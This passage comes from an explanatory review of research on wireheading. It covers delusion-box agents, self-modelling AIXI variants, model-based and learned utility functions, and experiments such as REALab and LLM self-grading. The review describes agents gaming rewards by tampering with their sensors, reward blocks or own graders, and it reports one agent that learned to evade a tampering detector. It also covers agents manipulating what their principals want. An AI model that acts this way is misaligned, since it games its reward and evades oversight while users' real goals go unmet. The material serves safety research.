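If the robot expects to keep working when the lid stays closed, it opens the lid only if $s$ is above 1/9. A robot that has always worked might well put $s$ lower. If somebody else opened the lid, and the robot expected its choice not to affect how it behaved later, it would start using the box immediately, because 1 is more than 0.5. So its record of working keeps it working only because it mispredicts what it would do with the lid open, a situation it has never been in.

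Catt and colleagues give conditions under which Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI, which would open the lid. One condition is that $\zeta$ includes Self-AIXI's own policy, but they did not construct a class of policies that meets it. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles. Catt and colleagues also require Self-AIXI to be "reasonable off-policy", and Wyeth and colleagues report that nobody has shown this condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments. The argument that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI is therefore still incomplete.

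### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI uses a single set of hypotheses to explain the whole history, with actions and observations treated alike. It predicts its next observation with

$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid ha)$$

where $w_i(ha)$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ after the agent has taken action $a$. In AIXI's version of this formula, the weights depend only on how well each hypothesis predicted past observations. In joint AIXI they also depend on how well it predicted the actions, including the one under consideration. The agent's own choice is therefore evidence about what kind of world it is in.

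Joint AIXI is not realizable because its hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate their probabilities from below, but its own policy is not. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They test Joint AIXI in a simple environment where the reward always equals the action (0 or 1).

For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI provably never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action. The Cartesian boundary is an advantage for this task, because AIXI's own mixture treats actions as inputs it doesn't have to predict, and so learns the environment whatever the actions are.

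In the copying environment, the agent receives whatever reward it requests. This makes it about the simplest possible delusion box, although Wyeth and Hutter do not describe it that way. Their result therefore means that joint AIXI might fail to learn that the box delivers the requested reward, but only if the history is uncomputable. If the agent settled into constant use of the box, requesting a reward of 1 at every step from some point on, its whole history would be computable, and Solomonoff's original theory guarantees that it would come to predict the next reward correctly.

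Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce one of the adversarial sequences. They also find that a small change, normalisation, removes the problem in deterministic environments. The probabilities of joint AIXI's possible next observations can sum to less than 1, and normalisation scales them up to sum to 1. If the mixture gives a probability of 0.6 to a matching reward, 0.1 to the other reward and 0.3 to no output at all, normalisation raises the 0.6 to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. With this change, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct observation approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that its hypotheses can express, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result for stochastic environments is unlikely, but the problem is open.

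### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a more general theory on the same idea. Their agent updates its beliefs about which universe it lives in after each action and each observation. A universe here is a hypothesis that generates both the agent's actions and its observations, so it describes the agent and everything around it.

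The agent's beliefs about itself and about the world can therefore depend on each other. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. An agent that treats its own choice as independent of the copy's will defect, because defection gives a higher reward whatever the copy does. The embedded agent knows that its copy cooperates in any universe where it cooperates itself, so it cooperates and does better. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory counts only what an action causes.

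Meulemans and colleagues avoid the division of zero by zero by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent must give every possible history a probability above zero, including histories in which it does things it has no intention of doing. It is enough for one hypothesis to describe a universe in which everything happens at random. The value of using a box is then always defined, but it may be badly wrong, because the agent's beliefs about an action it almost never takes depend on the few unusual universes in which it does take it.

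Meulemans and colleagues base learning on a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe. Under this condition, the agent's predictions about its future observations and actions converge to the correct ones. The condition is difficult to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior may change how it acts and therefore the universe it has to learn about. To satisfy it, they extend the method of reflective oracles and also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that can consistently predict universes whose agents use the same predictor.

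Some of their agents use the self-model for planning, as Self-AIXI does, but look several steps ahead before relying on it. Planning three steps ahead would be enough for the robot with the lid to choose to open it. Opening the lid and using the box twice would bring 0 + 1 + 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 5.5, even if the robot expected to go back to work afterwards, which is more than the 5 it would get by working throughout.

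Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting as if they could choose which universe to live in. The agents favour actions that shift their beliefs towards universes with high rewards. Later observations still rule out universes that do not fit them, and the convergence theorem applies to those that remain. But the rewards are part of what the agent observes, so a universe in which a delusion box supplies a reward of 1 at every step is as attractive to it as one in which it earns the same reward by doing its task.

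### Statement 1 for agents that model themselves

None of these papers considers Ring and Orseau's Statement 1, that a reward-seeking agent will use the delusion box, so the following is inferred from their definitions. It assumes that the reward is still part of the observation and lies between 0 and 1, that the box, if there is one, works, and that each agent compares its expected reward for a single step.

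Reflective AIXI treats its actions as inputs, so considering an action does not change its beliefs about the world. Both sides of the comparison therefore use the same $P(DB)$, and the original threshold still applies. The same is true of Self-AIXI when its current choice does not affect what it expects to do later. In the lid example, the robot's choice does affect what it expects to do later, and it could know for certain that it had a box and still not use it.

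Joint AIXI needs a new calculation, because it may assign one probability to having a box if it uses it and a different probability if it does not. Call these $P(DB \mid \text{use})$ and $P(DB \mid \text{no use})$, and assume normalised predictions. The two bounds become

$$v_{\text{use}} \ge P(DB \mid \text{use})$$

$$v_{\text{no use}} \le P(DB \mid \text{no use})\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB \mid \text{no use}) = 1 - (1-\bar r)\,P(DB \mid \text{no use})$$

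where $\bar r$ is again the reward the agent expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. The agent is certain to use the box once the first bound exceeds the second:

$$P(DB \mid \text{use}) + (1-\bar r)\,P(DB \mid \text{no use}) > 1$$

If the two probabilities are equal, the left side becomes $(2-\bar r)\,P(DB)$, and the condition reduces to the original one, $P(DB) > 1/(2-\bar r)$. The same calculation applies to Meulemans and colleagues' agents, which also update on their own actions.

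The table compares the two conditions for $\bar r = 0.5$. The second column gives the probability that the agent would use the box in a world with one, followed by the probability that it would try to in a world without one. Bayes' rule then gives the next two columns. A total above 1 guarantees that the agent uses the box.

| $P(DB)$ | Chance of use with a box / without | $P(DB \mid \text{use})$ | $P(DB \mid \text{no use})$ | Original total | New total |
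|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 / 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the agent believes that agents like itself mostly use boxes that are real. It therefore takes its own use of the box as evidence that the box is real, so it will certainly use the box at a point where the original argument does not determine whether it would.

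The third row could describe a robot whose designers first tested a copy of it. They usually gave the robot a real box if the copy left the box alone, and a dummy if the copy used it. Reaching for the box is therefore evidence that it is a dummy, although the robot's choice has no effect on which device it was given. A total below 1 does not prove that the robot will refrain, because the bounds are conservative. But if a dummy yields 0 and working yields 0.5 with either device, reflective AIXI would value the box at 0.7 and use it, while joint AIXI would value it at 0.44 and keep working.

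The last row is a milder form of the five-and-ten problem. The agent is 90% sure that it has a box and almost sure that it will not use it. It can imagine trying to use the box mainly in universes where it has malfunctioned, and most of those have no box. It therefore gives an attempt only a 15% chance of success. As long as it never tries, it gets no evidence that this estimate is wrong.

These effects depend on evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues mention the causal alternative, in which the agent updates its beliefs on its observations but not its actions. Such an agent would use the same $P(DB)$ on both sides of the comparison, so the original threshold would return.

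Predicting actions as well as observations also creates a new difficulty for the knowledge-seeking agent. If its utility were still $-\rho(h)$, with $\rho$ now covering both, the agent could raise its utility by acting unpredictably. Suppose its self-model gives each of two actions a probability of ½ at every step. Any ten actions would divide $\rho(h)$ by 1,024, even if the agent had set the delusion box to show nothing but zeros. A utility based on information gain would not reward such pure noise, although it would still reward the agent for learning how it tends to behave.

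## Utility functions that refer to the world instead of the observations

An agent with a delusion box can know that the floor is dirty and still get full utility from a picture of a clean one, because its utility function takes the picture as its input. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposed that the agent infer a model of its environment from its history and that its utility function score the states in that model instead. He got the idea from introspection. He could not see his dogs, but he judged their happiness from his belief that they were resting in the kitchen. Watching a film would change what he saw without changing what he believed about the dogs.

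### Scoring the model

The agent takes as its model the single program that best explains its history $h$, with a preference for short programs:

$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The program $q$ may involve chance, so the history may not settle which internal states $z$ it has passed through. The agent therefore averages over them:

$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z)$$

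The cleaning robot from the earlier example assigns a probability of 0.7 to a dirty floor, and a picture from its delusion box does not change that. If its utility is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, its expected utility is 0.3 with or without the picture, and only sweeping can raise it.

Using the box can also lower the agent's utility. In one of Hibbard's two examples, a switch takes a random position every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent observes the switch unless it uses a delusion box to choose its own observations. At each step it guesses the switch's next position, and it gets 1 for a correct guess. If it watches the switch, it can be sure of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it leaves the box on, the average falls to 0.5. A prediction-seeking agent in the same world would use the box and score 1, because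 its guesses only have to match what it observes.

The incentive to watch is weaker than these averages suggest. The agent needs to see the switch only once after each reset, so it could use the box on the other three steps and still average 0.875. In Hibbard's other example, the hidden state has a 1% chance of changing unexpectedly at each step, so even one step of delusion slightly lowers the agent's expected utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* acknowledges that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would have no reason to keep observing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* replies that our universe is stochastic, so no agent can predict it perfectly.

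A designer cannot write a utility function over a model that the agent has yet to learn. Hibbard's designer instead writes a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for something in its model that matches. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps learning. During an initial training period, the agent has a different utility function, possibly that of the knowledge-seeking agent. It also has to try the delusion box during this period. When it turns the box off after a step or two, its observation returns to the earlier value. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent learns to distinguish the switch from its observation of the switch.

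No experiment of this kind can separate two models that make identical predictions. In the earlier lever example, one modeller described the observed reward as the true pay, and another described it as the true pay inverted by the box. The difference did not affect a reward-seeking agent's choices, but it does affect the choices of an agent that values the true pay. If the first description is the shorter program, $\lambda$ selects it and the agent pulls the lever. If the second were shorter, the agent would leave the lever alone, and no observation could correct it. Hibbard does not discuss this case. He accepts that his approach will not work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know enough to make valid assumptions.

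### Learning what to value

Designers may not know how to specify what they want, even in terms of a good model. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed value learning, in which the agent learns which of many possible utility functions to use. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Value learning*, the agent has "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each one, given its history. If a robot is 80% sure that its owner wants a clean floor and 20% sure that she wants silence, noisy sweeping is worth 0.8 and standing still is worth 0.2.

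The agent's history now serves as evidence about its goal, which gives the agent a new reason to tamper with that history. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) warns that an agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it manipulates the learning process. Hibbard's agents face a similar conflict. A better model should lead to a more accurate utility function, but according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the agent might remove utility function updates from its design because they would interfere with maximising its current function.

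Learning can be in an agent's interests. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. But an agent willing to learn may still arrange to receive the evidence that makes its goal easiest to satisfy.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in a model where the evidence is a reward. The agent takes one action, $a$, which leads to a state $s$. A principal, meaning the person or program that judges the agent, has the true utility function $u^*$ and issues an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives

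$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ is the delusion function. Unlike the program in Ring and Orseau's delusion box, $d_s$ is part of the state, so it can represent the condition of a sensor, and any action that alters the sensor alters $d_s$. If the sensor is honest, $d_s$ is the identity function.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The distribution $B$ covers what will happen, including the state that an action leads to, $B(s \mid a)$, and the reward the agent will observe there, $B(r \mid s)$. The distribution $C$ covers what the principal wants. It gives each possible utility function a probability $C(u)$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the functions that assign the value $r$ to state $s$. When the agent observes a reward of $r$, it rules out every function that assigns a different value to $s$. To evaluate an action, the agent averages over the possible states, rewards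 and utility functions in turn:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

Without a further constraint, a value learner using this formula makes the same choices as a reward-seeking agent, even though $u(s)$ depends on the state. After a reward of $r$, every remaining utility function gives $s$ the value $r$, so their average is also $r$. The value of an action is therefore its expected reward.

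Everitt and Hutter add a consistency condition. The agent may take an action only if, for every reward and every state that the action might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

In other words, the rewards the agent expects to observe must be as likely as its beliefs about the principal imply. If the condition holds, the expected result of learning equals the agent's present belief:

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u)$$

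Putting this into the formula for $V(a)$ gives the main theorem:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by controlling it. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change one's belief that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. The principle is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics.

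### The chess player that loses on purpose

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess program can keep the game neutral or lose it, and it can also alter its reward sensor. It considers two utility functions, which both assign 0 to a neutral position. $u_1$ assigns −1 to a loss, while $u_2$ assigns 1 to a loss. The true function is $u_1$, and the program gives it a probability of 2/3. The table shows four of the program's options, including one that reverses the sign of every reward.

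| Action | Rewards expected under $B$ | Rewards expected under $C$ | Permitted? | Value without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, honest sensor | 0 for certain | 0 for certain | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 for certain | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | 1 |
| Lose, signs reversed | 1 (2/3) or −1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | 1/3 |

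An unconstrained program loses the game and fixes its sensor at 1. Only $u_2$ assigns a value of 1 to a loss, so the program becomes certain that its principal wanted it to lose. The condition leaves only the top two actions, and the program stays neutral because 0 is better than −1/3.

Everitt and Hutter say that the program may also fix its sensor at 0 or reverse the signs, regardless of which position it chooses, but by their own definition these changes pass the test only in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway. In the lost position, reversing the signs would pass only if the two utility functions were equally likely. The mistake does not affect the values of the honest actions or the theorem.

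With this condition, the designers don't have to list every way of tampering with a sensor, because the agent only has to compare two probabilities. But the designers do have to make sure that $B$ and $C$ already agree wherever the sensor is accurate. One method is to find a few states in which they know the sensor is accurate and work backwards from the rewards the agent expects there. For example, if the chess program expects −1 with a probability of 2/3 after a loss that the sensor reports accurately, then $C(u_1)$ must be 2/3.

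Everitt and Hutter tested this method in a small simulation with five inner states and four delusion functions, for a total of 20 states. The delusion functions left the reward unchanged, reversed its sign, fixed it at −3 or fixed it at 3. The agents could go directly to any state and had ten candidate utility functions. A reward-seeking agent always chose a state with the reward fixed at 3. The constrained agent worked out $C$ accurately from two states where the delusion function left the reward unchanged, and under most settings the condition permitted only such states.

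The simulation confirms that the calculation works when somebody tells the agent which two states to trust, but it does not show how the agent could find such states itself. Everitt and Hutter also leave open whether approximate agreement between $B$ and $C$ would be enough. The exact condition would forbid an honest action if $B$ assigned a reward probability 0.66 and $C$ assigned it 0.67, while a looser condition would permit some delusions. They analyse only a single action followed by a single reward, and extending the result to a sequence is another open problem.

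### A function of the state that rewards delusion

The appendix to the paper returns to Hibbard's claim that an agent has no reason to delude itself if its utility function depends on the state of the world. Everitt and Hutter divide each state into the delusion function $d_s$ and everything else, which they call the inner state $\check s$. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, then

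$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check s} B(\check s \mid a)\,u(\check s)$$

The delusion function disappears from the sum, so the agent gains nothing directly by altering its sensor. They call this result "no direct wireheading".

The result fails if the utility function can also depend on $d_s$. Their counterexample is

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s) = d_s(u'(s))$$

where $u'$ is the function that generates the inner reward. This is a legitimate function of the state, because the condition of the sensor is part of the state. It reaches its maximum when the agent fixes the sensor at 1. Scoring the world is therefore not enough to prevent self-delusion, because the world contains the sensor, much as the floor-cleaning robot's world contained a score register.

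A value learner may find it hard to rule out such a function. As long as the sensor is honest, $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ gives the same value as the inner reward. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to a function that scores the floor and 0.1 to one that scores the sensor. If it sweeps honestly and gets the floor half clean, both functions give 0.5. If it tampers with the sensor first and gets the floor only 48% clean, the average is

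$$0.9 \times 0.48 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.532$$

so a value learner that simply maximised this average would tamper. The consistency condition would stop it here, because the robot would be certain to observe 1 although $C$ gave that reward a probability of only 0.1. But suppose the designers had left the correct floor function out of the pool. Over a series of honest rewards, the evidence could eliminate every function that scored the floor and leave only the one that scored the sensor. $C$ would then also predict a reward of 1, and the tampering would pass the test. To exclude direct wireheading, Everitt and Hutter require every function in the pool to depend only on the inner state.

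A utility function can also depend slightly on the sensor. If altering the sensor never changes the utility by more than $\epsilon$, an agent can gain at most $\epsilon$ by doing so. Summing utility over every part of the world can keep $\epsilon$ small, because the sensor then makes up only a tiny part of the total. This works if the principal cares about all those parts about equally, which may be reasonable if the goal is for people to be happy, but not if it concerns a single chessboard.

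### The calculations that nothing can alter

These proposals define the agent's goal in terms of the world instead of its observations, but they keep the calculation of that goal outside the world. Hibbard's agent computes its model and utility where the environment cannot reach. *Model-based Utility Functions* proves that an agent need not change its own utility function, but the proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Hibbard acknowledges that the framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, which other agents may be able to corrupt. He suggests including that implementation in the agent's model, so that the agent can predict the effects of changing it.

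The cleaning robot shows why the protection matters. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to the floor being clean. If it looks, it has a 0.3 chance of becoming certain that the floor is clean and a 0.7 chance of becoming certain that it is dirty. Its average confidence that the floor is clean will still be 0.3, so it cannot expect to gain confidence just by looking. If it can write "clean" into its memory, however, its confidence will be 1 whether or not the floor is clean. As with an editable history, the agent has no reason to forge the entry if it scores plans with its present model, but this works only if nothing corrupts that model.

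Everitt and Hutter's agent needs the same protection for $B$, $C$ and the test that compares them. In the chess example, suppose a disk fault changes $C(u_2)$ from 1/3 to 1. Both distributions then predict a reward of 1 after a loss with the sensor fixed at 1, so the test permits the action and the program takes it. A realistic agent would have no reason to make this change itself, because it would judge the result by its present beliefs, but an intruder might.

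The paper also makes a "deliberate delusion" assumption, that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately alters it. Everitt and Hutter think this is natural, because tampering usually takes effort that an agent with no incentive to tamper would put to better use. They acknowledge that the agent might delude itself inadvertently or that somebody else might tamper with its sensor. But the assumption excludes accidents, such as the household robot short-circuiting if it went into the shower only to get clean.

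A single sensor fault could do lasting damage. Suppose the chess program loses an honest game, but a fault changes its observed reward from −1 to 1. The program then rules out the true utility function and becomes certain that its principal prefers it to lose. If it played again with those beliefs, it would lose on purpose, and the consistency condition would permit this. A rule that allowed for occasional sensor faults would prevent the program from becoming certain after one reward, but someone would have to specify how often such faults occur and in which states.

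### Stable pointers to value

Demski and Garrabrant describe a more general form of this problem. Suppose AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like. They hope AIXI will work out what they want, but it can get more reward by taking control of the button. The programmers might instead put the button inside the agent, in a box that decides when to issue rewards. The box could be intelligent and punish attempts to modify it. An agent whose goal is a high output from the box would still have a reason to take control of the box.

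The agent loses its incentive to hack the box if it uses the box to evaluate its plans before it acts. The plan to hack the box then gets a low score, because the box is still in its present state when the plan is scored. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of agent an observation-utility maximiser, a term they take from Dewey. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explains his own reluctance to take methamphetamine in a similar way. His model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he evaluates that future by what he values now.

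The designers still have to specify what the box should value. If they want the agent to learn this from people, it has to identify people in its model. Even if it succeeds, it may change what they want. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a drug makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that has correctly identified human preferences as what it should value could still give people the drug, because the new preferences are easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter's model excludes this case because they assume that the principal's utility function does not depend on the state of the world. A real principal is part of the world, and the agent's actions can affect what she wants.

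Demski and Garrabrant conclude that "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They want a stable pointer to value, an indirect reference to what people value that does not encourage the agent to tamper with whatever it refers to. Nobody has yet found a general way to build one.

An agent can also manipulate its own model. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple design in which one part of an agent tries to form accurate beliefs and another part uses those beliefs to measure its success. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to deceive the first. They acknowledge that real subsystems are unlikely to be such separate agents. But the design resembles a model-based utility function on a physical computer, where the planner may be able to affect the model it uses to measure its success.

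Decoupled reinforcement learning is a partial remedy because it gives the agent feedback about a state from other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a state comes from the state itself, so a broken sensor there can make the reward look high. With decoupled feedback, the household robot could learn about the shower from a report it receives in the kitchen, where water has not damaged its sensor. This helps if enough of the reports are accurate. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the difficulty is putting people into the feedback loop in the right way when they know much less than the system they are trying to guide.

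### Hibbard's reply on inaccurate models

A model-based utility function depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. Hibbard accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures "much simpler than wireheading". For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Any capable agent needs a reasonably accurate model to avoid such mistakes, so in his view the proposal requires little beyond what a designer would want anyway.

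This is a fair reply to the complaint that models contain errors, but it does not address a utility function that refers to the wrong part of an accurate model. A cleaning robot could have a perfect model of the floor, the camera and the image, and still have a utility function that refers to the image. Improving the model would only help the robot control the image more effectively.

Planning also makes some errors more important than others. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 plans that are each really worth 0.5, and its model values all of them correctly except one, which it values at 0.9. The model is right about 99.9% of the plans, but the robot will choose the one it has misjudged. If that plan involves covering the camera, the robot will expect a clean floor and then see no dirt, so it may never discover its mistake, unlike the person with the pistol, who discovers his as soon as he pulls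 the trigger.

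## Experiments with sensors and graders within the agent's reach

Researchers cannot directly test Statement 1, that a reward-seeking agent will use the delusion box, because the agents it describes need unlimited computing power. They have instead built small worlds in which a program with limited computing power can reach its own sensor, reward or grader. The most useful of these experiments test whether the agent will find the shortcut and learn what it does, which Ring and Orseau assumed.

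### A tile that rewrites the reward

*AIXIjs*, whose noisy tile trapped two of the knowledge-seeking agents, also demonstrates wireheading. An approximation of AIXI that plans six steps ahead searches a maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. A blue tile elsewhere in the maze alters the agent's sensors so that every later reward is the largest number feasible in the programming language, about $10^{16}$. The agent searches normally until the blue tile is within six steps, then goes straight to it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, since every action gives the same reward.

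The agent could alter only its incoming signals, because its beliefs, planner and program were outside the maze. It also headed for the blue tile before it had ever stood on it, so its model of the maze must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore starts with an agent that believes it has a delusion box, and does not show how an agent might come to believe this. The size of the reward also made the choice easy. Ring and Orseau's box gives a reward of at most 1, when an agent might get 0.9 without using it. In the maze, the possible reward was $10^{16}$, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it had an expected value of ten million.

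Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) built further versions of the blue tile in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They drew causal diagrams of an agent and its surroundings and identified six things an agent might alter to get more reward. The examples in the table apply their categories to a cleaning robot.

| What the agent alters | Example | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrites each reward as it arrives | Yes |
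| Reward function | Changes the rule so that every state earns the maximum | Yes |
| Observation signal | Sends itself pictures of a clean floor | Yes |
| Observation function | Rewires the camera to turn every scene into a clean floor | Yes |
| Belief | Writes "the floor is clean" into its memory | No |
| Belief update | Changes its code to treat any picture as proof of a clean floor | No |

An agent has a reason to make one of these changes only if the change affects its reward. It has a reason to alter observations if the reward function depends on the picture, and to alter beliefs if the function depends on the robot's beliefs.

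The simulations used grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed it. Majha and colleagues did not report rates or simulate the two changes to beliefs, which would have put part of the agent's reasoning in the environment.

Majha and colleagues' formal definition is less successful than their categories. They call an agent wirehead-vulnerable if its set of policies differs from that of an agent that can affect only the state of the world. If the set contains every policy available to the agent, any robot that can reach its camera is vulnerable, even if it never touches the camera. The definition works better if the set contains only the policies an agent would choose, which fits the paper's informal description. Even then, they concede, it may cover an agent that corrects its designer's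 mistakes.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments, contains a closer match to the delusion box. An agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. If the agent steps onto a tile with a bucket, all the plants look watered. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of this environment. GPT-5-mini observed an average reward of 13.26, but would have earned only 3.41 for the plants that were really watered. This is weak evidence that the model was seeking the reward from the bucket, because the prompts did not explain the task and the model may have wandered onto the tile. A comparison with a bucket that had no effect would help settle this.

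### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) varied the agent's access to its feedback. Their agent moves through simulated three-dimensional rooms and collects apples. Two blocks in the room store its reward as the distance between them along one axis, and the agent has no separate reward channel. At each step, software sets the distance by moving one block, the simulated physics runs, and the agent reads the resulting distance.

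If the agent pushes the block that the software moves, it corrupts only the next reading, but if it pushes the base block, it corrupts every later reading, because the software still measures from the base block's original position. Majha and colleagues treat changing a reward signal and changing the reward function as separate categories. Kumar and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent if they produce the same observed feedback, so moving the base block can stand for a lasting change to the function.

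The agent cannot reach its own source code or internal activations, so Kumar and colleagues call the platform "partially embedded". The researchers also keep a true reward outside the room, where the agent cannot influence it, and use it for evaluation.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on this platform. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The approval agents in the table learned by policy gradients, a method that makes actions with good feedback more likely.

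| Agent | Feedback during training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-embedded | True reward through a protected channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with detector | Reward read from the blocks, with a penalty for suspected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval | Approval of the action taken, read from the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
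| Decoupled approval | Approval of a separately chosen action, read from the blocks | 6% | 13.7 |

Putting the reward within the agent's reach had a large effect: the standard agent's tampering rate was 78%, and the non-embedded agent's was 6%. The standard agent's rate varied by 20% across three training runs, which is small compared with that gap. The non-embedded agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental collisions. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from carelessness, and they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

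The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering and honest behaviour. When tested on a previously unseen standard agent, it caught every episode of tampering. An agent trained with the detector's penalty then learned to spin between the blocks and move each one slightly at a time, which let it tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. The agent could find behaviour that the detector misclassified without needing access to the detector's code.

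Decoupled approval was more effective. Approval is a score for a single action that already takes its later consequences into account, so the agent doesn't have to plan for future rewards. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out action $a$ but asks for approval of action $k$. The feedback it observes is

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

where $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval of $k$ in state $s$. The error $c_{s'}$ depends on the next state, $s'$, which results from $a$.

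Suppose that collecting an apple has an approval of 1 and pushing a block has an approval of 0 but adds 20 to the reading. An ordinary approval agent observes 1 for the apple and 20 for the block, so it learns to push the block. If a decoupled agent chooses each action half the time, pushing the block adds an average of 10 to its readings, whichever action it asks about. It observes an average of 11 for the apple and 10 for the block, so the apple still looks better by 1.

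This works only if tampering shifts every approval by the same amount. An agent that could raise the approval of block-pushing alone would still have a reason to do so, and one that fixed the reading at a constant would learn nothing. The blocks produce simple shifts, so the experiment does not test the method on these other kinds of tampering. The approval scores also came from a network that had learned the task from protected rewards. A human supervisor might know less reliably which actions lead to the best results.

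The position of the blocks also mattered. In several experiments, the blocks were too far from the apples for agents to discover that they could tamper, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. Ring and Orseau's model assumes that its agent does not face this difficulty. The 78% therefore measures what a learner does when a chance to tamper lies near its path, not how often it would discover a distant one.

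### Language models that grade their own answers

An agent whose task includes reporting its own score does not need to search for a way to influence that score. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) proved when control of the reward channel beats honest work, then tested this case. They distinguish the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends on an observation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

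Their proof assumes that a manipulating action, $a_w$, is available in every state and always yields an implemented reward of 1. Actions that affect the observation only by changing the world yield at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is below 1. Each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Manipulating at every step is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value possible. Doing the task first is worth at most $r_{\text{task}}$ plus the highest possible value of the remaining steps, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The later steps can be worth the same in both cases, so manipulation gains its advantage on the first step, where it is better by at least

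$$1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, manipulation is worth 10 and starting with the task is worth at most 9.8. The result resembles Statement 1 for an agent that is certain its box exists and works. It does not apply if honest work can also earn a reward of 1.

Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the Control condition, the reward was an external score for the model's answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade was the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from using the grade as the reward.

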